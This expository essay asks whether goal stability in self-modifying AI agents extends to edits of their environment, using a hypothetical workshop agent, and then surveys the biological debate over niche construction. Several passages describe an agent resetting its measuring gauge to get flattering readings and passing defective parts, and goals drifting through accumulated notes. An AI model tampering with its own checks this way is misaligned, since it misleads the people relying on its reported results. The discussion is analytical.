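# Whether goal stability requires treating changes to the environment like changes to the self

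## What counts as a change to the self or to the environment

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to further a goal. Some agents can also change themselves. A program with access to its own source code can rewrite it, and a robot with arms can in principle open its own casing. Theorists usually start from the view that such an agent has reason to protect its goals, since a later version with different goals will probably not achieve the current ones.

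An agent's later behaviour depends not only on its code but also on the records it consults, the tools it uses and the place it works in, all of which it can alter. The question is whether, to keep its goals, an agent must treat changes to its environment the way it treats changes to itself. The answer depends largely on what "self", "goals" and "treat" mean.

### Policies, utility functions and goals

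Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give useful definitions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent submits an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from the history. A utility function scores possible histories by how well they meet the agent's goal. In their model, this score is the sum u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where each u is a number from 0 to 1 for one step, and γ is a fraction below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it selects actions it expects to lead to high-scoring histories.

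An agent can modify itself when its actions have two parts, one that acts on the world and one that selects the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. An agent that leaves itself unchanged selects the same one again. Self-modification in this sense includes more than editing source code. A Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because it will follow a different policy from then on. A program that learns from experience does not modify itself in this sense, even if it behaves quite differently after a year, because it is still applying the same rule to a longer history.

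An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, limits the argument for protecting one's goals to final goals, because any intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns.

Goal stability means that an agent's later conduct continues to serve the final goal it has now. A related idea is reflective stability. An agent's goals or way of deciding are reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep them when it considers changing them. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. Such an agent would approve of building another like itself, but it might also approve of building an agent that always seeks the highest utility, since that plan may clear the threshold too.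 Its way of deciding is therefore not reflectively stable. By contrast, the goal of an agent that wants only paperclips is reflectively stable, because the agent builds only successors that want paperclips.

An agent might firmly prefer to keep its goal and still end up working against it because of an accident or bad records. Yudkowsky's definition covers both rewriting one's own code and building a successor. A successor may be a separate machine, so the theory of goal preservation already extends somewhat beyond the agent's own body. The definition does not mention notes or tools.

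### A workshop with sealed code

Suppose that an agent runs a small machine shop. Its final goal is to make parts that meet a specification: steel pins, say, 20 millimetres across, give or take one hundredth of a millimetre. Nobody, the agent included, ever touches its code. The agent can edit three other things:

- the notes file that it reads before each job;
- the gauge that it uses to judge finished parts;
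- the layout of the workshop, meaning where the machines, stock and bins stand.

The first case is the agent's notes. On Monday the agent writes that steel from one supplier swells slightly after cutting, so pins should come off the lathe two hundredths of a millimetre under size. On Tuesday it reads the note and cuts accordingly. Its conduct has changed, which raises the question of whether its policy has changed too.

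Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat any persistent internal state, including memory, as part of what the agent observes. On their definition, the policy is the same on both days and only the input differs. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, place memory in the environment, which can overwrite it, and the agent controls its memory only as far as it controls its surroundings. They also hold the agent's code fixed while its memory changes, as in the workshop.

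*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates self from environment differently. It covers AI agents that update their own model, memory, tools or working procedure from experience. It defines the parameters of an agent's policy as the underlying language model together with its context, which includes the prompt and the memory, so by that definition Tuesday's agent has a new policy.

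No experiment could decide between these descriptions, because everything in the workshop happens the same way under both. But the choice of definition determines whether a theorem about what agents will do to their own policies covers the notes file. A reader who applies the theorem without checking which definition it uses may claim a guarantee that nobody has proved.

If the agent resets the gauge to show 20.00 millimetres when a pin measures 20.10, it will pass pins that the customer will send back. Gao and colleagues would count the gauge among the agent's tools, which are part of the agent system but not of its policy's parameters. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), assigns a robot's sensing hardware to the environment, along with whatever computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that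 a certain kind of agent will keep its utility function, but add in a footnote that the proof does not rule out a chess-playing agent tampering with the program that reports the state of the game to it. Resetting a gauge to get flattering readings is the same kind of tampering, while resetting one that has drifted is maintenance, even though both may involve turning the same screw in the same way.

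Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a system that edits its own means of judgement has a further problem. Perrier represents the system's updates and its means of telling one state from another as two mathematical operations, and asks whether their order matters. It would in the workshop, where sorting a bin of pins and then resetting the gauge gives different piles from resetting the gauge first. Perrier shows that where the order matters, any self-description the system builds from those means will generally not survive the update intact, unless the discrepancies happen to cancel. This is a remote concern for a gauge that only measures pins. But an agent that judges whether it is still doing good work by counting the pins that pass is using the gauge on itself, so it could reset the gauge badly and see its record improve.

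The layout looks like the clearest case of environment, and all of these definitions would class it that way, but it can serve as memory just as the notes file does. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other, earlier observation. Their example is the folded corner of a page: a reader who finds the fold knows that the page was once unfolded and that the reading stopped there. They trained simple simulated agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with and without a visible path. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and the shortest path in view collected more total reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Nobody had designed the agents to use the path as memory. The tasks were small, and the result concerns how much an agent needs to store rather than its goals. But it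 does mean that an agent that keeps unfinished pins on the left of the bench and finished ones on the right is, in effect, using the layout to record its progress.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the general reason why it is hard to sort changes into those to the self and those to the environment. It describes an agent that is a physical part of the world it acts on, made of the same stuff as everything around it. Such an agent faces threats from inside as well as outside, and there is no natural boundary between the two.

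### What "changing its future goals" can mean

An observer might describe any of the workshop edits as the agent changing its future goals. That description could mean several things, and an agent that cares about its present goal should be more troubled by some than by others.

A change to the self could mean a new final goal. In Bostrom's human example, someone who does not much like children may decide to have a child, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. In the workshop, the seal on the code prevents any rewriting of the utility function, but what the function refers to can still change. If the code contains only the goal "meet the specification" and the specification is in the notes file, editing the file may replace the goal, or may only give the same goal a new target. The change can also be slow. The essay *The alignment stability problem* points out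 that a system that keeps learning after its release may come to understand its goals differently without ever deciding to change them. The agent's notes might accumulate rulings on borderline pins until the agent counts pins it would once have scrapped as meeting the specification.

It could mean that the agent acts differently while keeping the same final goal. The line about the supplier's steel has this effect. Tuesday's pins are better if the measurement behind the note was right and all undersized if it was wrong, but either way the agent wants good pins as much as before.

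That second outcome shows how wide the definition of goal stability is. The definition concerns conduct, so it counts a run of undersized pins as a failure even though the final goal has not changed. A narrower definition would require only that the utility function stay the same. The workshop agent would then be stable by definition, whatever was in its notes or on its gauge, and the question about the environment would be settled without examining any cases. The wide definition avoids that, but it groups ordinary mistakes with something that looks more like corruption, so one has to check which of the two each example shows.

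Or it could mean new instrumental goals because circumstances differ. A cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to a friend's house now wants a patch, a pump and somewhere dry to work, but still wants to reach the house as much as before. In the same way, an agent that moves its lathe away from the stockroom may find that it now wants a trolley. Most changes to an environment affect most agents in this way, and the case for guarding one's goals gives no reason to resist it, because refusing new subgoals would make the original goals harder to achieve.

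Changes of this sort can still hinder an agent. The tyre makes the cyclist late, and a poor layout may mean the workshop makes many fewer pins. But the agent still serves its original goal as well as the new circumstances allow, whereas an agent that trusts a false note or a bad gauge does not. Arguments that the environment "changes an agent's goals" often rely on examples like the tyre, but those examples alone don't establish anything about goal stability.

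### What "treating alike" can mean

What it means to treat two changes alike is just as vague. A doctor may judge a change of diet and an operation in the same way, by what each is likely to do for the patient, but will still ask for signed consent only before the operation. Whether both count as "treatment" depends on how a textbook defines the word. Two things can therefore be treated alike in how they are judged, in whether they require consent, and in how they are classified, and each of these has a counterpart for agents.

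An agent might judge changes to itself and changes to its environment by the same calculation. It predicts what it would do later if it made the change, then uses its current utility function to score the histories that would result. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that does this for changes to its own policy. The calculation isn't specific to policies, so the agent could also use it to evaluate editing a line of notes or moving a shelf, provided that it can predict the effects.

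An agent might also give both changes the same special checks on top of the calculation, such as a backup copy, a trial run on scrap metal or the approval of the workshop's owner. These checks make sense where the calculation might be wrong and the error would be hard to notice or undo. But they take time, so an agent that sought approval before moving any bin would make very few pins.

Finally, a theory might put both changes in one category. Gao and colleagues go some way towards this. They count an agent as self-evolving if it uses its own experience to modify its parameters, context, tools or architecture to perform better, provided that the effect lasts and changes the policy. Edits to the notes and the gauge could qualify, but moving the lathe would not. Demski and colleagues let the theorist choose which modifications to include. For them, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at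 a later moment if the first would not prefer to modify the second, and any such claim is relative to a stated set of possible modifications.

Answering "yes" in one of these senses does not require answering "yes" in the others. Someone could hold that a single calculation suits every edit, but that only a few edits, some inside the agent and some outside, deserve special checks, and that the choice of category is mostly bookkeeping. Putting every edit in one category also would not show that a shelf needs the owner's approval.

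### Why biology is relevant

Biologists have argued for decades over a similar question: when an effect that runs through the environment deserves a category of its own, and what follows if it gets one. In the usual picture of natural selection, the environment sets the conditions and organisms adapt to them. But organisms also change their environment. Beavers, for example, build dams, and their offspring grow up beside the ponds. Some biologists hold that organisms steer their own evolution by changing their surroundings, a process they call niche construction. Others reply that the standard theory already accounts for such changes. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) uses "niche" to include an organism's surroundings, its influence on them, and even its goals, which the paper describes as varying with context and over time. The biological debate offers less on goals,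 because evolution has no final goal to protect, and what lasts from one generation to the next is a population's inherited traits and altered surroundings, not one agent's plan. Few authors have connected this literature directly with the theory of self-modifying agents, so most of the comparison is an analogy that still needs testing case by case.

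## Organisms that change their own selection pressures, 1982–2003

In the early 1980s Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist at Harvard, wrote a series of essays against the usual picture of natural selection, in which the environment changes only through outside causes such as climate and geology. If a river gets colder, for example, the fish with more fat leave more young, and after many generations most of the fish are fatter. Biologists call the cold water a selection pressure, meaning a feature of the environment that causes organisms with some inherited traits to leave more descendants than others. Lewontin objected that on this view the environment "poses the problem" and organisms are only candidate solutions. Some biologists did hold this view. *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction* (Laland and Sterelny, 2006) notes that the evolutionary biologist George Williams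 was still writing in 1992 that organisms adapt to their environment and never the reverse.

Lewontin wrote each picture as a pair of equations, which Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) reproduce in their book *Niche Construction*. The standard pair is:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O is the state of the organisms, E is the state of the environment, and d/dt means the rate of change over time. In the first equation, how organisms evolve depends on both their current state and their environment. In the second, how the environment changes depends only on the environment itself. Ice ages can still come and go, but one could in principle work out the environment's whole history from the second equation, without knowing anything about the organisms, and then use that history in the first.

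Lewontin thought that another pair came closer to nature:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The extra O in the second equation removes that shortcut, because nobody can now work out how the environment will change without also working out how the organisms will change, and vice versa. Suppose the same species of rodent lives in two valleys with the same soil and weather, but only the rodents in one valley dig. Under the standard equations, the two environments always stay the same as each other, but under Lewontin's they begin to differ as soon as the digging starts. The two populations then face different selection pressures and may come to differ even in traits unrelated to digging.

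The equations predict nothing until someone specifies f and g. The standard pair is the special case of Lewontin's in which organisms affect their surroundings too weakly or too briefly to matter. George Gaylord Simpson and Theodosius Dobzhansky, two founders of modern evolutionary theory, believed this was the normal case for every species but humans. Odling-Smee and colleagues counter with examples, including a leaf-cutter ant nest whose builders had brought up about 40 tonnes of soil. They also acknowledge that biologists already had models of some kinds of feedback, such as two species evolving in response to each other.

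### The beaver's dam

Richard Dawkins approached the same facts differently in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, which biologists usually look for in its body and behaviour. Dawkins argued that some of a gene's effects outside the body are traits too. On this view, a beaver's dam, lodge and lake belong to its extended phenotype, and natural selection shapes them as it shapes the beaver's teeth. Beavers whose genes lead them to build better dams leave more descendants, so those genes spread.

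One can also describe the dam as part of the environment that selects beavers. The dam creates a lake, which alters the flow of the river, the cycling of nutrients and the plants along the bank. Genes that play no part in building may do better or worse in this changed environment, including those that affect the tail, feeding habits, resistance to disease and social life. Odling-Smee and colleagues accept Dawkins's account but object that he traced the dam's effects back only to the genes behind the dam, and left out its effects on all the others.

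The two descriptions agree about the beavers, the dam and the lake, but they differ on where the organism ends. Dawkins counts the dam as part of the beaver, while the other description counts it as part of the environment and follows how it affects the beaver in return. The workshop agent's notes file could likewise be counted as part of the agent or part of its environment. For the beaver, the choice probably influences what a biologist thinks of measuring. Somebody who regards the dam as a trait will ask whether building it benefits the beaver, and somebody who regards it as a habitat is more likely to ask how living there has shaped the beaver's tail. Biologists went on to dispute whether the second description also identifies a separate cause of evolution.

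### What niche construction includes

Odling-Smee and colleagues define niche construction as the process by which organisms, through their metabolism, activities and choices, modify their own niches or those of others. The process must change the relationship between an organism and its surroundings, so a bird that moves to a warmer valley counts even if it barely alters either valley. The change need not benefit the organism. Animals that eat up their own food supply also construct their niche, in a negative sense.

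By this broad definition every living thing is a niche constructor, but much of what organisms do to their surroundings has no effect on evolution. Selection works over many generations, so a changed selection pressure affects evolution only if it lasts. A short article by Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996), also called *Niche Construction*, explains two ways it can last.

One way a change to the environment can persist is for each generation to make it again. Spiders don't inherit webs, which may last less than a day, but they do inherit the genes for building them, so a spider nearly always has a web around it. Over time, this may have favoured further traits. Some spiders of the genus *Cyclosa*, for example, build dummy spiders in their webs, probably to distract the birds that hunt them.

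The other way is for the change itself to outlast the organisms that made it. Earthworms mix, drain and enrich the soil, and in temperate grassland they eat up to 90 tons of it per hectare in a year. A worm that hatches today lives in soil that many earlier generations have altered. Odling-Smee and colleagues use the term "ecological inheritance" for the changed environment, and the changed selection pressures, that organisms leave their descendants. This inheritance can also span just two generations. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick inherits that nest. This has probably favoured chicks that hatch early and push the host's eggs out.

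Ecological inheritance resembles the inheritance of property more than the inheritance of genes. Parents copy their genes once, to their own offspring, whereas altered soil only has to stay where it is. Any organism can leave it to any other, related or not, at any time of life, and offspring can change the conditions under which their parents live. Odling-Smee and colleagues add that an inherited environment typically carries no information or instructions, although it affects which genes succeed. A notes file is a poor match for earthworm soil in this respect, because it contains information that an agent reads.

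### Starting a change and cancelling one

Niche construction can create a new selection pressure or protect organisms from an existing one. The reference page *Types of niche construction* calls these inceptive and counteractive niche construction.

Dairy farming is a likely example of inceptive construction. When people began to keep cattle, they apparently created a new advantage for adults who could digest milk, and a gene that allows this became more common among them. British tits may have begun something similar when they learned to peck through the foil on milk bottles and drink the cream. The 1996 article suggests that the new food could favour different digestive enzymes, though nobody knew whether it had.

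Counteractive construction keeps conditions as they were. Many wasps and bees warm the nest in cold weather by working their muscles, and cool it in hot weather with drops of water that evaporate. The brood's temperature therefore changes little, so there is less pressure on the insects to evolve a tolerance for heat or cold. Earthworms are a more extreme case. Their ancestors lived in water, and they still have the kidneys of a freshwater animal. Odling-Smee and colleagues attribute this to the worms' tunnels, their mucus and the leaf litter they drag below ground, which solve a water-balance problem that would otherwise have favoured a body better suited to land.

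The worm is relevant to goal stability because it has kept its old kidneys by changing its surroundings. An agent might likewise edit its workplace to keep it stable, which would keep the agent's conduct steady and protect its goals. The comparison is limited because the worm does not dig for the purpose of keeping its kidneys.

### A model with two genes

Lewontin's second pair of equations couldn't be used for calculations until someone specified the functions in it. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1996) supplied some in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, using two genes. The first gene affects how much an organism changes its environment, and the second affects how well it fares in the resulting environment. In a hypothetical earthworm example, one gene might influence how thoroughly the worm processes soil, and the other how much mucus it secretes.

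The same three biologists give the formulas in a later paper, *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (2001), which treats the constructing behaviour as learned from parents rather than genetically inherited. This version behaves exactly like the 1996 model if children take after their parents with no bias towards either behaviour and no other selection acts. The model works in three steps.

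1. The first gene has two versions, E and e, and only carriers of E build up a resource. Let x be the frequency of E in a generation, from 0 to 1.
2. The amount of the resource, R, is the average of x over the last n generations, including the present one. It too runs from 0 to 1.
3. The second gene has versions A and a, and each organism carries two copies. The resource adds εR to the fitness of an organism with two copies of A, ε(1 − R) to that of one with two copies of a, and ε√(R(1 − R)) to that of one with a copy of each.

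Fitness here is a number proportional to an organism's chance of surviving to breed, and ε sets how strongly the resource affects it. If ε is positive, selection favors A when R is above 0.5 and a when R is below 0.5. At 0.5, all three types are equally fit.

### What happens when building stops

Suppose n is ten and every organism has been building for at least ten generations, so R is 1. Then all building stops. One generation later, the average covers nine generations with building and one without, so R is 0.9. It falls by another 0.1 each generation until it reaches 0.

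The table shows what happens to the second gene during the change. It uses an ε of 0.3, a value Laland and colleagues use in their plots. It assumes no other selection and starts with A as half of all copies of the gene.

| Generations since building stopped | Resource R | Fitness with two copies of A | Fitness with two copies of a | Share of A after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.03 | 52.7% |
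| 2 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 54.7% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 56.0% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 56.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 56.7% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 56.0% |

A keeps spreading for four generations after the last organism stops building. In the fifth generation the resource favours neither version, and in the sixth selection turns against A. Because A has already spread, its share does not drop below the original half until the tenth generation. A biologist who watched only the first four generations would see selection still favouring A and might conclude that the end of building had made no difference.

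This is evolutionary momentum, in which a population keeps evolving in the same direction after the process that drove it has stopped or reversed. In the example, the resource starts to shrink at once, and momentum comes from the time it takes to fall below the threshold. But if the constructing gene has been spreading and then levels off, the resource R can keep growing for some generations, until the average catches up with the present frequency.

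A sudden and complete stop simplifies the arithmetic but is genetically unlikely. If the share of builders fell by ten percentage points each generation, builders would be in the minority from the sixth generation on, but selection on the second gene would not reverse until the tenth.

Evolutionary inertia is the corresponding slowness to leave a settled state. Suppose nobody has built anything for ten generations and then everybody starts at once. Over the first four generations, R rises to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and selection still works against A, the version that will eventually benefit. A gains nothing until the sixth generation. A population in this position does not respond in the new direction for some time, and moving it takes longer or requires unusually strong selection.

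The delay can also change where the population ends up. A rare version of a gene may disappear before conditions favour it, and selection cannot bring it back. In the 2001 paper, when the constructing behaviour spreads slowly, A can fall below one copy in ten million before it begins to recover. A small population would lose A before that recovery could begin.

### What the length of the delay depends on

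Averaging ten generations equally is one way to represent a resource that builds up. Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, point out that recent generations may count for more, because weather and wear erode older work, or that the earliest may count for more. Different weights change when selection reverses in the ten-generation case. If the weights fall evenly from ten for the present generation to one for the oldest, selection reverses in the fourth generation after building stops. If they rise evenly from one to ten instead, it reverses in the seventh.

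Organisms are also seldom the only influence on a resource. Laland and colleagues give the example of Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa, who cut clearings in the rainforest to grow yams. Water collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in it, and malaria became more common. The increase in malaria favoured the sickle-cell version of a blood gene, because a single copy gives some protection against the disease. Farming affected the gene only through the standing water, and the amount of water also depended on rainfall. A plot of the spread of yam farming against the gene's frequency would therefore probably show no clear relationship.

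For such cases the three biologists use a second formula, which they had introduced in a genetic model in 1999. When organisms add to the resource, it reads:

Rₜ = k₁Rₜ₋₁ + k₂xₜ + k₃

Here k₁ is the fraction of the old resource that survives into the next generation, k₂ is how much the builders add, and k₃ is how much arrives without them. Suppose again that R has reached 1 when building stops. If half of the resource survives each generation and other sources add 0.1, R falls to 0.6 and then to 0.4, so selection on the second gene reverses in the second generation. If four-fifths survives and other sources still add 0.1, R falls towards 0.5 without reaching it, so the old selection weakens but never reverses.

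Telling these two cases apart requires knowing how durable the organisms' work is and what else maintains it. Knowing whether the organisms are still building is not enough. Similarly, how long the workshop agent's old notes affect the work depends on how long the file lasts and who consults it, whether or not the agent still writes notes.

### Outcomes that the outside environment would not produce

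So far the resource has been the only thing acting on the second gene. Usually other features of the environment would also act on it, and niche construction can then change the final outcome as well as its timing. In one set of values from the 2001 paper, outside conditions give organisms with two copies of A a fitness of 1.1, those with one copy 1.0 and those with none 0.9. Under these conditions alone, A would spread until every organism had two copies.

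If every organism builds a resource that harms carriers of A, with ε at −0.3 and R at 1, fitness with two copies of A falls to 0.8, while the other two fitness values stay the same. Organisms with one copy of each version now do best, so neither version can eliminate the other, and the population settles with A at one third. Laland and colleagues had concluded in 1996 that niche construction can produce such lasting mixtures. They also found that it can destroy mixtures that would otherwise last, and can spread a harmful version of a gene through a whole population.

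These results show what can happen under chosen formulas, in an isolated population that mates at random. Laland and Sterelny acknowledge that the two-gene models are specialised, but add that other kinds of model, such as models of mothers' effects on their offspring, give consistent results. Culture may shorten the delays, because a habit that people prefer to copy can spread much faster than a gene, so the resource crosses its threshold sooner. If the preference is strong enough, a habit can spread to everyone even when natural selection works against it.

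## The dispute over niche construction as a separate cause, 2004–2026

Biologists on both sides of this dispute agree that organisms change their surroundings in ways that can alter selection pressures. They disagree about whether niche construction is a cause of evolution alongside natural selection, or just one of the many things that can cause natural selection.

### Dawkins's objections

In *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* (2004), Richard Dawkins, the best-known critic, stood by his idea of the extended phenotype but objected to two things that advocates of niche construction had added.

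Dawkins thought the term "niche construction" was too broad. Earthworms line their burrows with leaves, and selection has probably favoured this because it helps the worms. They also change the chemistry of the soil, probably as a by-product of living there. Dawkins wanted to keep "niche construction" for activities that selection has shaped to benefit the organism, and to call the by-products "niche changing". Laland and Sterelny quote him as calling the temptation to use one name for both "little short of pernicious".

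He also rejected the idea that causation runs in a loop between organisms and their environments. He meant causation in a statistical sense. In experiments, changing an animal's genes sometimes changes its body, but changing its body never produces a matching change in its genes, so causation runs only from genes to bodies. On this view, a dam is one more effect of a beaver's genes. If earlier selection explains why beavers have those genes, it also explains the dam, which need not be counted as a separate cause of evolution.

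### Whether earlier selection explains what organisms build

Laland and Sterelny answer that this argument needs two assumptions and that both are wrong. The first is that genes favoured by earlier selection are responsible for whatever organisms build. The second is that, if so, building has no causal importance of its own.

They describe the woodpecker finch of the Galápagos as a counterexample to the idea that genes are always responsible. The finch learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine. Selection gave it a general ability to learn, but no genes specify the use of spines. The habit gives the finch food it could not otherwise reach, and has probably favoured a bill that can hold a tool over the long, sharp bill of a true woodpecker.

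Even where genes do control the building, those genes may have spread because of what earlier generations built. Many birds' nests evolved through a series of small changes, each of which could alter the selection pressures on other traits, such as mating rituals or living in colonies, and so make some later genetic changes more likely. Laland and Sterelny compare this to how selection explains a bird's camouflage. Selection makes one helpful mutation common, which gives the next one many more chances to appear alongside it, even though selection doesn't produce the mutations themselves. They argue that biologists who credit selection with the camouflage for this reason should credit niche construction in the same way.

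Advocates of niche construction as a separate cause think that Dawkins's statistical test gives a different result for environments than for bodies. If a population keeps altering its surroundings in the same way for long enough, the alterations will come before genetic changes and correlate with them. Researchers can test this by preventing some populations from altering their surroundings and comparing how they evolve. This is the sort of experimental evidence Dawkins asked for, although a critic could still ask where the tendency to build came from even if the result were positive.

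The reference page *Why is niche construction contentious?* acknowledges that most evolutionary biologists probably assume earlier selection explains any bias that niche construction introduces, but argues that it explains only part of what organisms build. The size of that part seems to vary greatly between cases, and Dawkins's account fits the beaver better than the finch.

### How much the definition should cover

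The philosophers of biology Paul Griffiths, Samir Okasha and Kim Sterelny also worried that the definition was too broad. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman replied in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction* (2005), a year before Sterelny co-wrote the defence described above.

Okasha wanted to limit the term "niche construction" to organisms that alter their own niche. He thought that bacteria that release oxygen construct a niche in a different sense from beavers, because the effects come so long after the activity. Laland and colleagues see only a difference of degree between one beaver's large, immediate effect and one bacterium's tiny effect, which matters when it accumulates. An earthworm has both kinds of effect, since its burrow helps it at once and its changes to the soil accumulate. A single activity may also affect the organism that performs it, its neighbours, other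 species and distant descendants, so classifying activities by whom they affect would often put one activity in two categories.

Sterelny distinguished organisms that control their environment from those that merely affect it. Laland and colleagues replied with the example of snails in the Negev desert that eat lichens growing just under the surface of limestone. To reach the lichens, the snails must swallow rock, which they excrete as soil at about one metric ton per hectare per year. Eating lichen may well be an adaptation but has little effect on the desert, whereas making soil is a by-product that affects the whole ecosystem.

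The reply accepts that selection can shape an adaptation in ways that it cannot shape a by-product, which is why a weaverbird's nest has a structure that a heap of litter lacks. The distinction therefore matters to anyone studying how the building itself evolved. It matters much less to someone studying how the altered environment affects other traits, because those traits face the new selection pressure whether the alteration is an adaptation or a by-product.

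*The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), which Kevin Laland, an advocate of niche construction, wrote with four sceptics, sets out each side's answers to the other. The sceptics make a more pointed version of the earlier charge that the definition is too broad. They point out that it includes the layer of warm air around a mammal's body, and even the chemicals that its corpse releases into the ground. If the term covers everything an organism does to the world, they argue, then biologists have studied niche construction since Darwin, in their work on social behaviour, mate choice and species that evolve in response to each other. Yet the advocates wrote on the first page of their 2003 book that biologists had done little to investigate the role of such activities in evolution.

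The advocate replies that a broad definition does not make every act important. Discarded shells and hoof prints deserve the label only where it helps, for instance when other animals use the shells or when the prints accumulate and affect later generations. Biologists had studied many such effects piecemeal but had paid too little attention to those that reach organisms indirectly through physical resources.

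This reply removes the contradiction, but it also weakens the claim that niche construction is everywhere. Under so broad a definition, a biologist learns almost nothing from being told that a species constructs its niche. Laland and Sterelny rightly note that metabolism and growth are also universal and are still useful concepts, but the interesting claims about niche construction concern particular effects on particular traits. The sceptics also find it hard to reconcile such a practical attitude to the label with the advocates' calls to overhaul evolutionary theory.

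### Two accounts of lactose tolerance

The joint paper compares the two sides' accounts of one example in detail: why the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, became common among adults in dairy-farming populations.

In the sceptics' account, dairy farming changed people's diet, so genetic differences in digestion became correlated with fitness. Natural selection then made the helpful gene variants more common. The sceptics accept that farming is part of the explanation, but they hold that selection caused the evolutionary change, as it would have after a change of climate.

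The advocate thinks this account treats the most important event as background. Farming started the process, and earlier selection does not adequately explain farming, because people learned it from each other and there are no genes for keeping cattle. The spread of lactose tolerance may in turn have led people to rely more on milk.

The spread of lactose tolerance may have depended heavily on culture. Laland and Sterelny report that in a model Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza published in 1989, the gene for tolerance could become common in the roughly 300 generations available only if the children of milk users were very likely to use milk themselves. If a significant proportion of them gave it up, the gene would not spread. The model could therefore explain both why tolerance spread and why it differs between populations.

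Biologists working with the standard account had long favoured the hypothesis that the genes for lactose tolerance spread first and dairy farming followed. Later research, much of it by people sympathetic to niche construction, showed that farming came first. The advocate counts this as a success for his approach. The sceptics reply that scientists often get a hypothesis wrong even when the theory behind it is sound, and that standard theory explains the corrected order just as well.

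Both sides acknowledge that they now differ more in their style of explanation than in their findings or predictions. The example therefore cannot settle which account is right, but it shows that people can look for a feedback's cause in the wrong place even when their theory can describe the feedback.

### Whether dairy farming is like a change of climate

The comparison with climate depends on what counts as an evolutionary process. The sceptics define evolution as change in how common different stretches of DNA are in a population, and recognise four processes that cause it: natural selection; mutation, which creates new versions of genes; migration, which brings in versions from other populations; and genetic drift, which changes their frequencies by chance.

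A colder climate can cause natural selection, but nobody adds climate to this list. The sceptics think adding niche construction would confuse a process with one of its causes.

The advocate gives several reasons why the changes organisms make to their environment differ from other environmental changes. Genetic or learned information guides what organisms do to their environment, so the changes are not random and can produce conditions that would never arise otherwise. The changes also depend on the state of the organisms. An ice age may come whatever the local cattle-keepers do, whereas the supply of milk depends on how many people keep cattle. Lewontin's two pairs of equations differ in the same way. Finally, organisms tend to change their surroundings in the same way generation after generation, which can push selection in a consistent direction.

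Advocates argue that anything that systematically biases selection in this way should count as an evolutionary process. Some other biologists use the word at least as broadly. Laland and Sterelny cite a 1986 review in which John Endler listed 21 evolutionary processes, including sex and how far organisms disperse. They add that whether something is a process or a background condition depends on the question. A biologist studying how rabbits evolve resistance to a virus can take it for granted that rabbits breed in warrens, but one studying how rabbits and hares came to differ can't take this for granted, because hares don't use warrens.

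*Organism-Constructed Environments are Different*, a web page from the advocates' side, describes a study that sorted traits in published research by whether organisms had constructed the source of selection on them. Selection from constructed sources varied less than selection from other sources. Two people who sorted the traits independently largely agreed, and the conclusions held when the researchers deliberately misclassified a tenth of the data. This counts against treating dairy farming as just another change of climate. But a deep cave also provides steady conditions and is not considered an evolutionary process, so steadiness alone cannot settle whether niche construction is a separate cause.

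### Whether niche construction makes organisms fit their surroundings

Natural selection tends to keep traits that raise fitness and remove those that lower it, so over time it produces organisms that look designed for their environment. Organisms can change their surroundings in ways that help or harm themselves. Parasites competing inside one host, for example, may take so much from it that they kill it sooner. The sceptics see no mechanism in niche construction that would keep the helpful changes and discard the harmful ones.

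The advocate agrees that niche construction can do harm but expects it to help the constructor on average, at least in the short term. An animal that altered its surroundings at random would not live long, and selection or learning would soon eliminate information that led to harmful changes. Changes that help at first can still do damage later as their effects build up.

This reply is a partial concession to the sceptics. If niche construction usually helps because selection has weeded out organisms that did it badly, then selection is at least one of the processes that remove harmful niche construction. Learning works differently, since an individual can drop a bad habit without anyone dying. The advocate's main claim is that niche construction steers selection, which it could do without working like selection. Both sides think that observation could in principle show how often organisms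 improve their surroundings for themselves, though they disagree about how easy this would be to measure.

Laland and Sterelny use the earthworm, which has freshwater kidneys, to raise a different question: why do organisms suit their surroundings? Earthworms fit the soil largely because they have changed it. If "adaptation" means only that a species changes to suit its environment, this is not adaptation, but it still produces a good match between the two. On this view, biologists must explain this match as well as the traits of organisms. Natural selection may be enough to explain the traits but leave part of the match unexplained.

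### Whether the idea has led to anything new

Neither side of the joint paper claims that niche construction theory makes predictions that standard theory could not make in principle. The sceptics would not accept a major revision without such a prediction. The advocate thinks this standard is too strict, because biologists could also have used older ideas to derive the predictions of kin selection, the theory of how helping relatives can spread an organism's genes. A new framework can be useful because it leads people to do work they could have done before but didn't.

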